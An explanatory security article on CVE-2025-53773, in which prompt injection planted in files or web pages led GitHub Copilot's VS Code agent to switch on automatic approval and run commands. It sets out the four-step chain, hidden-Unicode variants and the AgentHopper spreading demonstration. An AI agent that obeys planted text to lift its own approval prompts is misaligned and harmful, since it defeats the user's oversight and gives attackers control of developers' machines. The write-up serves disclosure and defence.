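# CVE-2025-53773: how prompt injection switched GitHub Copilot to automatic approval and ran code

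## Before June 2025: Copilot gains an agent that can edit files and run commands

CVE-2025-53773 is a security flaw in GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Its "CVE" number identifies it in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The flaw affected Copilot in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), until Microsoft patched it in August 2025. An attacker could plant text in a source file or on a web page. When Copilot's agent read that text, the agent could edit a settings file in the project to turn off all requests for the user's approval, then run the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. Security researchers call this remote code execution.

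The attack ran on features that Microsoft had built on purpose, two of them only months old.

### The agent loop

By the spring of 2025, Copilot's chat panel in VS Code had three modes. Ask mode answered questions, and edit mode changed files but didn't run anything. In agent mode, the newest, a language model worked through a task by calling tools that could read files, edit them and run commands. Microsoft previewed agent mode on 24 February 2025 in VS Code Insiders, the editor's test edition. It reached the regular edition with version 1.99, which GitHub (2025) announced on 3 April. By 19 May, programmers could also use it in Visual Studio, Eclipse, Xcode and the JetBrains editors (Microsoft, *Agent mode for every developer*, 2025).

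According to *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025), the editor starts a task by sending the model the user's request, a summary of how the project is organised, a few facts about the machine such as its operating system, and a description of every available tool. Each tool description is a short text with a list of parameters. For example, the description of the file-reading tool contains instructions to supply a path and a range of lines, and to call the tool again if the model needs more.

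The model only produces text, so it relies on VS Code to edit files and run commands. It requests an action by writing a tool call. VS Code performs the action, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes either another tool call or its final answer. If a test fails, the output includes the error message, and the model tries a different edit.

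Michael Stepankin, a security researcher at GitHub, walked through one such exchange in GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. A user who has connected VS Code to GitHub's MCP server asks Copilot what is in a particular GitHub issue, a page where people report bugs in a project or discuss changes to it. (An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and the editor may start it with a shell command.) VS Code sends the model the question, context from the open project, and the tool definitions. The model replies with a call to the tool that fetches issues. VS Code runs that tool and adds the issue's text to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes a summary. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects, so the text may come from a stranger.

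### Why planted text can steer the agent

VS Code labels each message it sends as Copilot's standing instructions, the user's input, an earlier reply from the model, or tool output. According to GitHub, the service behind the editor then joins these messages into a single text for the model to process. Copilot's standing instructions suggest that the user's words are instructions and that tool output is data, but nothing enforces this distinction.

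An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

Prompt injection is older than coding agents. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, coined the term after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the passage contained an instruction to do something else. The name alludes to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for data such as a username. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar remedy in language models, though he noted that one GPT-3 model already took instructions and input in separate fields and was still vulnerable.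 By April 2023 he had added that such a remedy looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current model designs.

In Goodside's example, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone else could carry out the attack by leaving text where a model would later retrieve it. The paper listed public code repositories among the possible hiding places and compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. That comparison is close to literal for an agent with a terminal, though a little loose for a chatbot that summarises web pages.

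Stepankin found that tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, into doing something quite different from what the user had asked. The models often ignored a malicious instruction at first, so the attacker had to work on the wording. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but he could still trick it reliably. VS Code also ran its models at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that makes a model's answers to the same input more consistent. This helps programmers, but it also means that an injection that has worked once will probably work again.

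Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later advised developers to design systems assuming that models will be fooled. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the agency called language models "inherently confusable" and warned that an attacker who fools a model could do as much damage as one with direct access to its tools. On that view, the safety of agent mode depends on what the tools can do and when a person must approve their use.

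### Which tool calls asked first

The user allows or refuses a tool call through a confirmation prompt, a dialog the editor shows before the call runs. GitHub described this as the primary defence against prompt injection and the model's own mistakes. Confirmation is set up separately for each tool: a tool's code may include a step that prepares a confirmation message, and a tool without that step can run without confirmation.

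Microsoft described the approval rule in two ways. The April announcement, *Agent mode* (Nikolic, 2025), said that every tool call needed the user's approval except for built-in tools that only read. Visual Studio Code's instructions for users, *Use agent mode in VS Code*, gave a narrower rule, under which Copilot asked before running a terminal command or a tool that was not built in. Editing files is a built-in action but not a read-only one, so it needed approval under the first rule but not the second. In practice the second was right. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that the agent could create and change files in the project without approval.

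In mid-2025 the main tool calls divided like this:

| Tool call | Confirmation prompt? |
|---|---|
| Reading a file in the project | No |
| Creating or editing a file in the project | No, though the user could undo the change afterwards |
| Fetching a web page | Only for sites outside a list of trusted domains |
| Installing a VS Code extension | Yes |
| Running a terminal command | Yes |
| Calling a tool from an MCP server | Yes, unless the user had saved an approval for it |

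The agent saved its edits to disk before the user reviewed them. VS Code then highlighted each change and offered two buttons, Keep and Undo. Keep looked like approval but did nothing, as GitHub acknowledged, because the file was already saved. Microsoft chose this design because the agent works in small steps across several files, and a compiler or test can only check what is on the disk. When Nikolic introduced the preview, he described approval as the safeguard for terminal commands and undo as the safeguard for edits.

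Letting the agent save edits before the user reviews them is reasonable for ordinary source code, because a bad function usually does no harm until something runs it, and the user has time to notice. It is not reasonable for files that a program watches and reloads, such as VS Code's own settings files, because changes to them take effect before the user has looked at them.

GitHub's reason for not asking about every edit was that approving each tool call would be tedious. Frequent prompts also weaken security, since people who see too many stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, a rival coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published that figure while arguing for fewer prompts, and it conceded that most of them probably concerned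 safe, routine commands, which attentive users would also approve, so inattention may only partly explain the high rate. The security company Tenable raised the same concern about Copilot in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, warning that people in agent mode may approve actions rapidly without fully understanding them. Asking users to confirm every edit might well have made the prompt before terminal commands less effective.

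### Settings that travel with a project

A VS Code user's personal settings apply to every project. A project can also have its own workspace settings file, .vscode/settings.json, which changes how the editor behaves for that project. Teams use it to share formatting rules, for example. The file is stored with the project, so anyone who copies the project also gets its settings.

Project settings were a known hazard long before Copilot had an agent. Some settings hold the path of a program for the editor to run, and a malicious project could point such a setting at malicious code. Microsoft's defence is Workspace Trust, a feature that opens an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode until the user declares it trusted. Dias (2021) explained in *Workspace Trust* how the VS Code team arrived at this design. The team had been adding a separate permission dialog for each new danger, which he called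 "a losing battle". It then tried an unobtrusive notification, but people ignored it. Participants in user studies assumed that they had broken the editor and tried to repair it. The team therefore settled on a blunt question, shown when a folder first opens, that asks whether the user trusts the people who wrote its files.

If the user says no, VS Code enters Restricted Mode. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, this disables or limits tasks, debugging, extensions and the riskier workspace settings. It also disables Copilot's chat. If the user says yes, those limits go away and the question does not appear again. The user can also trust a parent folder, which extends trust to every project inside it.

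Microsoft came to rely on Workspace Trust as protection against prompt injection. Visual Studio Code's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025), the notes for a release of 9 July, cites this protection in explaining the team's approach to approving terminal commands automatically. In October 2025 Microsoft responded similarly to Tenable about an injection hidden in the name of a project file, saying that the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust and was not a vulnerability.

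This argument has some force when the planted text is inside the folder, because the user has vouched for the people who wrote it. It is much weaker for everything else that an agent reads. A web page, a GitHub issue or a reply from an MCP server can enter the conversation long after the user chose to trust the folder, and its author may have nothing to do with the project. That choice is also weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because anyone who wants Copilot's help with a project has to trust the folder first, including a developer who wants help understanding unfamiliar code.

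### Global auto-approve

Version 1.99 brought agent mode to ordinary users and introduced an experimental setting that lets all tool calls run without confirmation. The setting was called chat.tools.autoApprove until September 2025, when Microsoft renamed it chat.tools.global.autoApprove. Programmers call running tools without confirmation "YOLO mode", from "you only live once".

Microsoft warned in Visual Studio Code's release notes, *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025), that users who turned on global auto-approve would have no chance to cancel "potentially destructive actions". Visual Studio Code's guide to agent mode suggested turning the setting on only while connected to a remote machine. It added that a container on the developer's own computer, or any environment with access to the developer's credentials, would still carry some risk.

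Version 1.99 also had a milder option, which let a user approve a tool once and have VS Code remember the approval for the session, for the project or permanently. This did not cover terminal commands. VS Code had no list of commands that could run without asking until version 1.102 in July, which added one as an experiment and left it empty by default. For about three months, a developer who was tired of approving the same test command could avoid the prompt only with a setting that turned off all approval prompts.

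People used the automatic approval setting. In June 2025 a user complained on X that clicking "Continue" was like a full-time job, and Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, replied by recommending the setting. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) repeated the advice, along with Microsoft's warnings.

Turning off permission prompts saves clicks, and it also lets an agent work without someone sitting beside it to approve every few steps. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) said that Claude Code without the prompts felt like "a completely different product". He had put it in a container and asked it to get a text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded after 40 minutes and three further messages from him, while he had breakfast and tinkered with other projects. In the same talk he told his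 audience never to use the mode outside a sandbox, because they should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model controls what the agent does next.

VS Code's global auto-approve setting, which turned off every confirmation prompt, was experimental but came with the standard edition of the editor. Embrace The Red reported that VS Code would accept the setting from the workspace settings file. The agent could edit that file without asking, so it could turn off the prompts by adding one line, even if the developer had never read the warnings or chosen to enable the setting.

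## May to August 2025: how the attack worked and who found it

Johann Rehberger, who tests systems by attacking them, was suspicious when he noticed that Copilot could write to project files without asking. According to his blog, Embrace The Red, he went looking for VS Code features that depend on settings inside the project folder, and quickly found global auto-approve. The attack he built from it has four steps:

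1. The agent reads planted text. Rehberger put his in a source code file because that was easiest to test, but a web page, a GitHub issue or a reply from an MCP server could also carry it.
2. The model follows the planted text and requests an edit that adds the auto-approve line to the workspace settings file. If the project has no such file, the agent creates one.
3. VS Code reloads the file and applies the new setting at once.
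4. The model requests a terminal command, and VS Code runs it without a confirmation prompt.

The same planted text can work on different operating systems, because it can tell the model to choose a command to suit the machine.

The Keep and Undo buttons did not interrupt the attack, because VS Code had already saved the new line. Undo could remove the line, but it could not reverse a command that had already run. When Michael Stepankin of GitHub tested a similar attack, his calculator opened before he could respond or review the edit. GitHub pointed out that the changed file was clearly visible in the editor, which made this attack easier to notice than some others Stepankin had found. An attentive user could notice the edit, but perhaps only after the command had run.

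### A developer asks for a code review

The security company Persistent Security also reported the flaw, and its write-up, *Part III*, describes an ordinary way to trigger it. A developer copies ("clones") a small project from GitHub. The code is harmless, but someone has planted instructions in the README, the file that introduces the project. The developer opens the project in VS Code and asks Copilot in agent mode to review the code.

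| What happens | What the developer sees | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer opens the folder | A question about whether they trust the people who wrote its files | Yes, once for the folder |
| The agent reads the code and the README | Copilot working on the review | No |
| The agent adds the auto-approve line to the workspace settings file | A highlighted change with Keep and Undo buttons, after VS Code has saved it | No |
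| VS Code applies the new setting | No dialog | No |
| The agent runs the attacker's command | A calculator, in the demonstration | Normally yes, but the new setting has turned the prompt off |

The developer makes only one security decision, at the start. A real attacker would probably choose a command that did not open a window.

Persistent Security's simplified version of this example shows a setting with a different name. Rehberger and GitHub both identify the setting as chat.tools.autoApprove.

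An attacker who controls a whole project may not need the agent to edit the settings file, because they could presumably add the auto-approve line before the developer clones the project. The agent's ability to write the line matters more when the attacker controls only a piece of text, such as an issue on someone else's project.

### Four conditions

The attack works only if all four of these conditions hold: untrusted text reaches the model, the agent can write files without approval, VS Code reloads its settings while the agent is working, and the agent can change the file that contains the approval setting.

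An agent that never read untrusted text would give an attacker nowhere to plant instructions, but it would also be much less useful. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) doubted that people could avoid untrusted text, because they paste bug reports into these tools and send agents to consult web pages.

Rehberger's preferred remedy was to require approval before the agent could write a file, and he noted that many other editors already showed changes for approval first. The developer would see the auto-approve line before it took effect and could refuse it. The attack could no longer run unattended, though a developer with approval fatigue might still approve the change.

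If VS Code read its settings only at startup, the agent could still add the line, but the terminal command that followed would bring up the usual confirmation prompt. However, a developer who missed the edit would lose the prompts the next time they opened the project.

The remaining option is to prevent the agent from writing to the file that holds the approval setting, wherever that file is. Planted text might still lead the agent to damage other files, but it could not turn off approval prompts by changing that setting. Moving the setting out of the project folder would not have been enough in May 2025, when Stepankin got the agent to edit his personal settings file, which is outside any project.

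Willison saw the same pattern in several flaws that Rehberger published that August. In each, the agent had permission to write files and used it to give itself more dangerous permissions. Rehberger considered this a fairly common design flaw that developers should catch easily through threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attacker could misuse each part of a system.

### Who found it

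At least three researchers came across the underlying weakness within about five weeks.

Stepankin seems to have been first. He was assessing the security of Copilot's chat extension on GitHub's behalf, and set out to make a model do something malicious without the user's confirmation. He found several ways, and in two of them Copilot read his GitHub access token from a local file and sent it to an outside website.

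His third attack, in a test dated 27 and 28 May, used the agent's ability to edit files. He planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Copilot about the issue. The agent changed the entry for GitHub's MCP server in his user settings, so that VS Code would open the calculator when it tried to start the server. VS Code reloaded the entry, and the calculator opened. This attack did not need global auto-approve, because VS Code launched the program itself and the agent never had to use the terminal tool, which asks for confirmation.

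Rehberger reported his version to Microsoft on 29 June. Microsoft reproduced it and asked whether he had found anything else. He then found other files that could lead to code execution if the agent changed them, including the one that defines a project's automated tasks. A few weeks later, Microsoft's security team told him that it was already tracking the issue. Rehberger did not say whose report had reached Microsoft first. He published his account on 12 August, the day Microsoft released its patch.

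Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also found the flaw. In June, the company reported it to Microsoft, GitHub and GitHub's rival GitLab. Persistent Security listed GitLab's AI assistant, GitLab Duo, among the affected products. GitLab's *Securing AI together* (2025) confirmed that the company had raised "a complex prompt injection issue with industry-wide impact". GitLab added protections before releasing its Duo Agent Platform in public beta in July. It did not explain how the attack worked against its own product, so it is hard to tell how closely that flaw resembled Copilot's.

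The fourth name is Ari Marzuk, who later found the same weakness in many other coding tools. In August, Rehberger wrote only that Marzuk "seems to" have discovered the flaw in parallel. His December conference slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), credited both Vervier and Marzuk with reporting it to Microsoft. He gave no date for Marzuk's report.

When several people find the same flaw within months of a feature's release, an attacker could plausibly have found it too.

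### What the demonstrations showed

Rehberger published videos of the attack opening a calculator on Windows and macOS, which security researchers often do to prove harmlessly that they can run a program on someone else's machine. He reported that the auto-approve setting worked on Linux as well. In another demonstration, Copilot downloaded malware and connected the test machine to a command server, from which an attacker can keep sending instructions. This is stronger evidence of what a real attack could do because it shows continuing control rather than a single command.

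Persistent Security demonstrated the attack with several models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Gemini model. It reported that the attack still worked when its researchers disguised the planted text, for example by translating it into several languages. The company thought the settings change could also work in edit mode and perhaps in ask mode, but it described the attack as most immediate in agent mode.

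Neither Rehberger nor Persistent Security gave a success rate. Their videos show that the chain could work from beginning to end, but not how often it would work on a stranger's machine with a different project and request. Persistent Security acknowledged that the real exploit took more persuasion than its simplified example. But an attacker who plants text in a popular project does not need the attack to work every time.

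In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often prompt injection succeeds against Copilot and Cursor, another AI code editor. They wrote 314 malicious instructions based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They hid the instructions in coding rule files, which developers download to tell an agent what style and libraries to use. They then gave both editors ordinary programming tasks, using Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro models. The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time, depending on the editor and model.

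Those figures do not measure the success rate of CVE-2025-53773, which could be lower or higher. The researchers had already switched on automatic command execution, so they tested only how readily the agent ran a planted command. In Rehberger's full chain, the agent must change that setting first. The researchers also planted their commands in coding rule files, which exist to give the agent instructions. A model might be less likely to follow a command in a README or on a web page. But they used one standard template for all their attacks, and a determined attacker could keep adjusting the wording for a particular model.

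Rehberger also tried hiding the instructions in Unicode characters that a model can read but a person cannot see, so that a developer who checked the file before asking Copilot about it would not see them. This worked several times, but he called it very unreliable. Models often refused the hidden instructions, some models were not vulnerable, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters. He expected such attacks to improve. In December, heise online's *39C3* quoted him as saying that Gemini 2.5 was "really good" at interpreting hidden characters and that Gemini 3 was "exceptional". His example there was a GitHub issue with hidden instructions for an agent, not the Copilot attack.

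### Could the attack spread by itself?

Persistent Security called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an attack could copy itself from one victim to the next. It suggested that an attacker could plant text instructing Copilot to insert the same text into every file it worked on. A developer who asked for help tidying code would then spread the instructions without knowing it. When other developers copied that code and asked their own agents about it, those agents would insert the instructions into more files.

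Persistent Security argued that the attack could cause "widespread infection" across many teams, and it had some evidence. One of its videos shows the planted text copying itself from a submodule, a project nested inside another, into the main project. This was a single step of copying on one developer's machine. The company promised a fuller demonstration of self-replicating prompts in the following days.

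The company compared the danger to the Melissa, Code Red and SQL Slammer outbreaks, which it described as spreading without user intervention. Code Red and SQL Slammer did spread automatically between vulnerable servers, but Melissa needed people to open an infected Word document. Melissa is the closer comparison, because a developer has to bring the infected code to an agent.

Rehberger later built a working example. *AgentHopper*, the last post in his August series on Embrace The Red, describes a program that spreads between code repositories through coding agents. The spread begins when planted text takes over a developer's agent, which downloads and runs the program. AgentHopper searches the machine for other repositories, inserts the planted text at the start of source files, and uploads the changes to GitHub. When another developer downloads the changed code and asks an agent about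 it, that agent also downloads AgentHopper.

AgentHopper differs from the mechanism that Persistent Security proposed. The model only has to run one program, which does the copying. Ordinary software copies text much more reliably than a language model that has to do it during every edit.

The planted text contained separate instructions for four agents. It had GitHub Copilot turn on its auto-approve setting. It had Amp Code and AWS Kiro edit their own configuration files, Amp Code to add a fake MCP server and Kiro to permit all terminal commands. Amazon Q Developer already allowed a command that could start other programs, so that attack didn't need to change any settings. All four flaws existed at the same time for a few weeks that summer, and the vendors fixed them all before Rehberger published.

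Rehberger kept the experiment small by requiring his approval before AgentHopper changed each repository, confining its spread to a demonstration repository, and restricting which internet addresses could download the program. He showed that the copying mechanism worked, but not how far AgentHopper would spread among people who were not expecting it.

An uncontrolled version would have met several obstacles. It could upload changes only to repositories the victim had permission to change. Embrace The Red recommended branch protection, a GitHub feature that restricts direct changes to a project's important branches, and a passphrase on the keys developers use to upload code, both of which make it harder for malware to push changes unnoticed. The planted text was also in plain view at the top of each infected file, though an attacker could try to disguise it better.

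Rehberger called AgentHopper a virus rather than a worm because each new infection needed a person to ask an agent about the infected code. He argued that this could change as companies put coding agents into the automated systems that build and test software. An agent that reviews every change automatically would not need a developer to ask.

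## August and September 2025: the CVE record and Microsoft's fixes

After Johann Rehberger reported the Copilot attack, Microsoft told him that it was already tracking the issue and that a patch would come by August, according to Embrace The Red. Microsoft released the patch and the CVE record on 12 August 2025, 44 days after his report, as part of Patch Tuesday, its monthly batch of security updates.

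Microsoft had reserved the CVE number on 9 July, ten days after his report, according to MITRE's public catalogue entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Companies can reserve numbers in advance, so the date doesn't show when Microsoft accepted that the flaw was real.

Microsoft credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk in its advisory, which the public database GCVE has copied as *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025). Microsoft added one of these credits on 5 September and revised one on 8 September. Michael Stepankin isn't credited, although his employer, the Microsoft subsidiary GitHub, said the outside reports highlighted the same underlying problem he had found. AI Era's *CVE-2025-62453*, an entry on a later Copilot flaw, dates GitHub's account of his work to 25 August.

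### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger's Copilot article was the twelfth of 29 posts in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) that he wanted to raise awareness of prompt injection and of the danger of relying too much on language models' output. He also wanted to put pressure on companies, arguing that the industry needed to assess reports and fix flaws faster. Vendors had already fixed many of the flaws in the series, but he planned to publish some that they had not responded to.

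The full list in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* covers products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and smaller companies. Twelve of the 29 titles are about leaking data, and five are about running commands or code. Halfway through the month, Willison called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how common these flaws still were, almost three years after people began discussing prompt injection.

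Microsoft did fairly well by the standards of the series. It answered Rehberger, gave him a target date and met it, but the CVE record it published is harder to defend.

### The record covers Visual Studio, not VS Code

Microsoft listed one affected product, Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14, from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code. The record's title also mentions GitHub Copilot, but Microsoft listed no affected Copilot versions.

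The public demonstrations ran in VS Code. Persistent Security said both VS Code and Visual Studio were vulnerable, but described the August patch as one for Visual Studio. The CVE programme added Rehberger's article about VS Code to the record as a reference.

A company that used this CVE record to decide what to update would find old copies of Visual Studio but miss VS Code. Microsoft does publish CVE records for other VS Code vulnerabilities. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025), a security company's summary of Microsoft's data, covers one from November, CVE-2025-64660.

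Agent mode had been available in Visual Studio since May, so that editor may well have had the same weakness. Microsoft told customers to install version 17.14.12 but didn't explain in its advisory what the update changed.

### Was it command injection?

Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection. Stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) defines this as building a command from outside input without neutralising special elements that could change the command. For example, if a program inserts a filename containing a semicolon into a terminal command, the terminal may treat whatever follows the semicolon as a second command. The programmer can prevent this by rejecting such names or marking the semicolon as ordinary text.

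In the Copilot attack, however, the terminal ran the command that the model had requested, and the planted text could be ordinary language, with no special character for VS Code to neutralise. The label fits better if the whole prompt counts as the command and the model as the program that receives it, since outside text did change what the model tried to do. But language models have no equivalent of neutralising special characters, the usual remedy.

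"Improper access control" would have better described the part of the flaw that Microsoft could fix. The agent could change a setting that limited its own permissions, and Microsoft could prevent that without making any model immune to planted text. According to STAR Labs, Microsoft used the "improper access control" label for the November flaw. A programmer who reads "command injection" may look for unsafe characters, while one who reads "improper access control" is more likely to ask which files the agent can change.

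### How the score comes to 7.8

Microsoft gave the flaw 7.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula for comparing security flaws. The formula assigns a weight to each of Microsoft's ratings:

| Property | Microsoft's rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attack takes place) | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
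| Privileges the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| Action by a user | Required | 0.62 |
| Harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for all three | 0.56 each |

The first four weights determine how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the last determines how much harm it can do:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

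The total is about 7.71. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 7.8, in the "High" band that runs from 7.0 to 8.9. (This impact formula applies because Microsoft rated the flaw's "scope" as unchanged, meaning that the harm stays within the same security boundary as the flawed program.)

The "local" rating is the most open to argument, because Microsoft also called the flaw remote code execution. Microsoft explains in its advisory that "remote" refers to the attacker's location, while the attack itself takes place on the victim's machine. CVSS likewise rates an attack through a malicious document as local, even if the attacker sends it from another country, because the document does nothing until the victim opens it.

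That comparison works well for a developer who downloads a project and asks Copilot to review it, but less well when the agent fetches a web page or a GitHub issue during a task, because the planted text then arrives over the network without the developer opening anything. A "network" rating would raise the first weight from 0.55 to 0.85 and exploitability from 1.83 to about 2.84. The total would then be 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

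Microsoft did choose "network" for the November flaw, which scored 8.0 rather than 8.8 because the attacker needed some privileges beforehand. The two flaws may differ in ways that justify the different ratings, but the contrast suggests that there is no obvious way under CVSS to rate attacks through text that an agent retrieves by itself.

The "low" complexity rating is also debatable. It means an attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly, but this attack depends on a model following planted instructions. VS Code's temperature setting of zero made the model's response more predictable, though the attacker still had to find wording that worked. A "high" complexity rating would have reduced the score to 7.0. None of these alternatives would have moved the flaw out of the "High" band, so the arguments about the score matter less than the missing product.

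Microsoft also published a temporal score of 6.8, which adjusts the base score for circumstances that can change. An official fix existed, which multiplies the score by 0.95, and Microsoft rated the exploit code as "unproven", which multiplies it by 0.91. Its full confidence in the report leaves the score unchanged:

Temporal score = 7.8 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 6.74, which rounds up to 6.8

The "unproven" rating was out of date almost at once, because Rehberger and Persistent Security both published working demonstrations. The CVSS rating for that situation is "proof-of-concept", which would have raised the temporal score to 7.0. Microsoft last updated its part of the record in February 2026 and left the rating as it was.

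### "Exploitation less likely"

Microsoft judged that attackers were less likely to exploit the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) lists it in one row of a long table and gives no indication that anyone had disclosed or exploited it before the patch.

On 13 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment to the CVE record. It rated the technical impact as "total", meaning a successful attacker gains full control of the vulnerable software. It recorded no exploitation and listed the attack as not automatable.

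CISA's "no" is compatible with Persistent Security's claim that the flaw was "wormable". CISA asks whether an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding a target to running code on it, and here a developer still had to ask Copilot about the infected project. An attack can copy itself to new projects and still need a person each time, as AgentHopper did. CISA's answer was reasonable for a developer using an editor, but less so for the automatic code review that worried Rehberger.

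A later statistical forecast of exploitation was also low. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) gives the flaw's score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In June 2026 the estimate was about 2.6%, but this was still higher than for 83% of the vulnerabilities in the system, most of which attackers never exploit.

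### Was VS Code fixed on 12 August?

In his article about VS Code, Rehberger wrote that the August Patch Tuesday release had fixed the flaw. But the only update listed in Microsoft's advisory is for Visual Studio.

Microsoft could stop the attack in VS Code by requiring approval before the agent edited the workspace settings file, or by making VS Code ignore the auto-approve setting when it came from a project. It is unclear from the public record whether Microsoft had done either by 12 August.

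It probably had not required approval in the standard edition. Almost two weeks later, GitHub said confirmation for edits to sensitive files was "coming soon" and already available in Insiders, the test edition.

Microsoft may have restricted the setting. The latest monthly release at the time of the patch was version 1.103, from 7 August. Visual Studio Code's release notes, *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), don't mention a change to where users or projects could turn on auto-approve. Two smaller updates followed, with separate lists of fixes, so Microsoft could have made the change without describing it in the main notes.

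In *Getting YOLO mode in GitHub Copilot with VS Code*, the programmer Karpiniec (2025) described using VS Code with a Codespace, a development machine that GitHub hosts in the cloud. In November he found that global auto-approve had no effect when he set it on his own computer, and that he had to put it in the remote machine's settings. So by then VS Code accepted the setting in some places but not others. But he didn't mention trying the workspace settings file, and his account comes three months after the patch, so it is only weak evidence about what the patch changed.

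If a project file could still turn on auto-approve after 12 August, users of the standard edition were exposed for up to 30 days after Rehberger publicly explained the attack. The next monthly release, version 1.104, came out on 11 September.

### What changed in VS Code

Between early August and mid-September, Microsoft announced several relevant changes. The attack had required four conditions: untrusted text reached the model, the agent could write files without approval, VS Code reloaded its settings during the task, and the agent could change the file that held the approval setting.

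| Date | Change | Effect on those conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August (version 1.103) | A dialog asks the user to trust an MCP server when it first starts after a change | Removes none, but interrupts Stepankin's attack, which changed an MCP server's entry |
| By 25 August | The agent needs confirmation to open unfamiliar web addresses | Reduces the untrusted text that reaches the model, but files and GitHub issues can still contain it |
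| By 25 August | The agent can no longer edit files outside the project folder | Protects the user's personal settings, but not the workspace settings file |
| 11 September (version 1.104) | Sensitive-file confirmation | Removes unapproved writing for listed files, so the agent can't change the approval setting on its own |
| 11 September (version 1.104) | A warning appears when global auto-approve is first used | Removes none, but gives the user a chance to stop before a command runs |
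| 11 September (version 1.104) | Global auto-approve gets a new name | Removes none, but breaks planted text that uses the old name |

VS Code may still have allowed edits to files outside the project if the user confirmed them. GitHub wrote that VS Code "no longer allows" such edits, but elsewhere in the same article it described a requirement for confirmation. The September release notes, Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), also list these files among those that need confirmation by default.

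Microsoft introduced the warning and the new name because it had seen users turn on global auto-approve "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wrongly believed they needed it to approve selected terminal commands automatically. Microsoft deliberately did not carry the old setting over to the new name, so everyone who had turned it on, by choice or by accident, had to turn it on again to keep using it. This also cancelled the setting in any project where planted text had added it under the old name. An attacker who learned the new name could use it instead, but the warning would then appear. Karpiniec saw the warning the first time Copilot tried to run a command in each session.

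Sensitive-file confirmation dealt most directly with the flaw. By default it covers common system folders, files outside the project and "dotfiles", which have names that begin with a dot and often hold configuration. The workspace settings file is in the .vscode folder, and GitHub had given configuration files as an example of what the feature was meant to protect. Users can change the list of protected files through another setting, but an agent that tried to shorten the list by editing a settings file should trigger the same confirmation prompt.

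The same release made unexpected edits a little harder to notice, because VS Code collapsed the list of changed files by default and showed only a count of files and lines. Asking the user before a dangerous edit therefore became more important than relying on them to spot it afterwards.

Rehberger had wanted the agent to ask before changing any file. Microsoft's fix exempts ordinary source code, which limits approval fatigue, but it works only if the list of protected files includes every file that can cause code to run. Rehberger had already told Microsoft about the file that defines a project's automated tasks, and he warned in August that one agent could rewrite another agent's configuration. The defaults Microsoft described would not protect a configuration file with an ordinary name in an ordinary project folder unless someone added it to the list.

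## November 2025 to December 2026: the same weakness in other files and tools

Microsoft's September fix relied on a list of files that the agent could not edit without asking. Ten weeks later, Microsoft had to fix VS Code again. It published the new flaw, CVE-2025-64660, on 20 November. The flaw affected versions before 1.106.2, according to GCVE (2025). Planted text could lead the agent to edit a different configuration file that overrode the project's settings.

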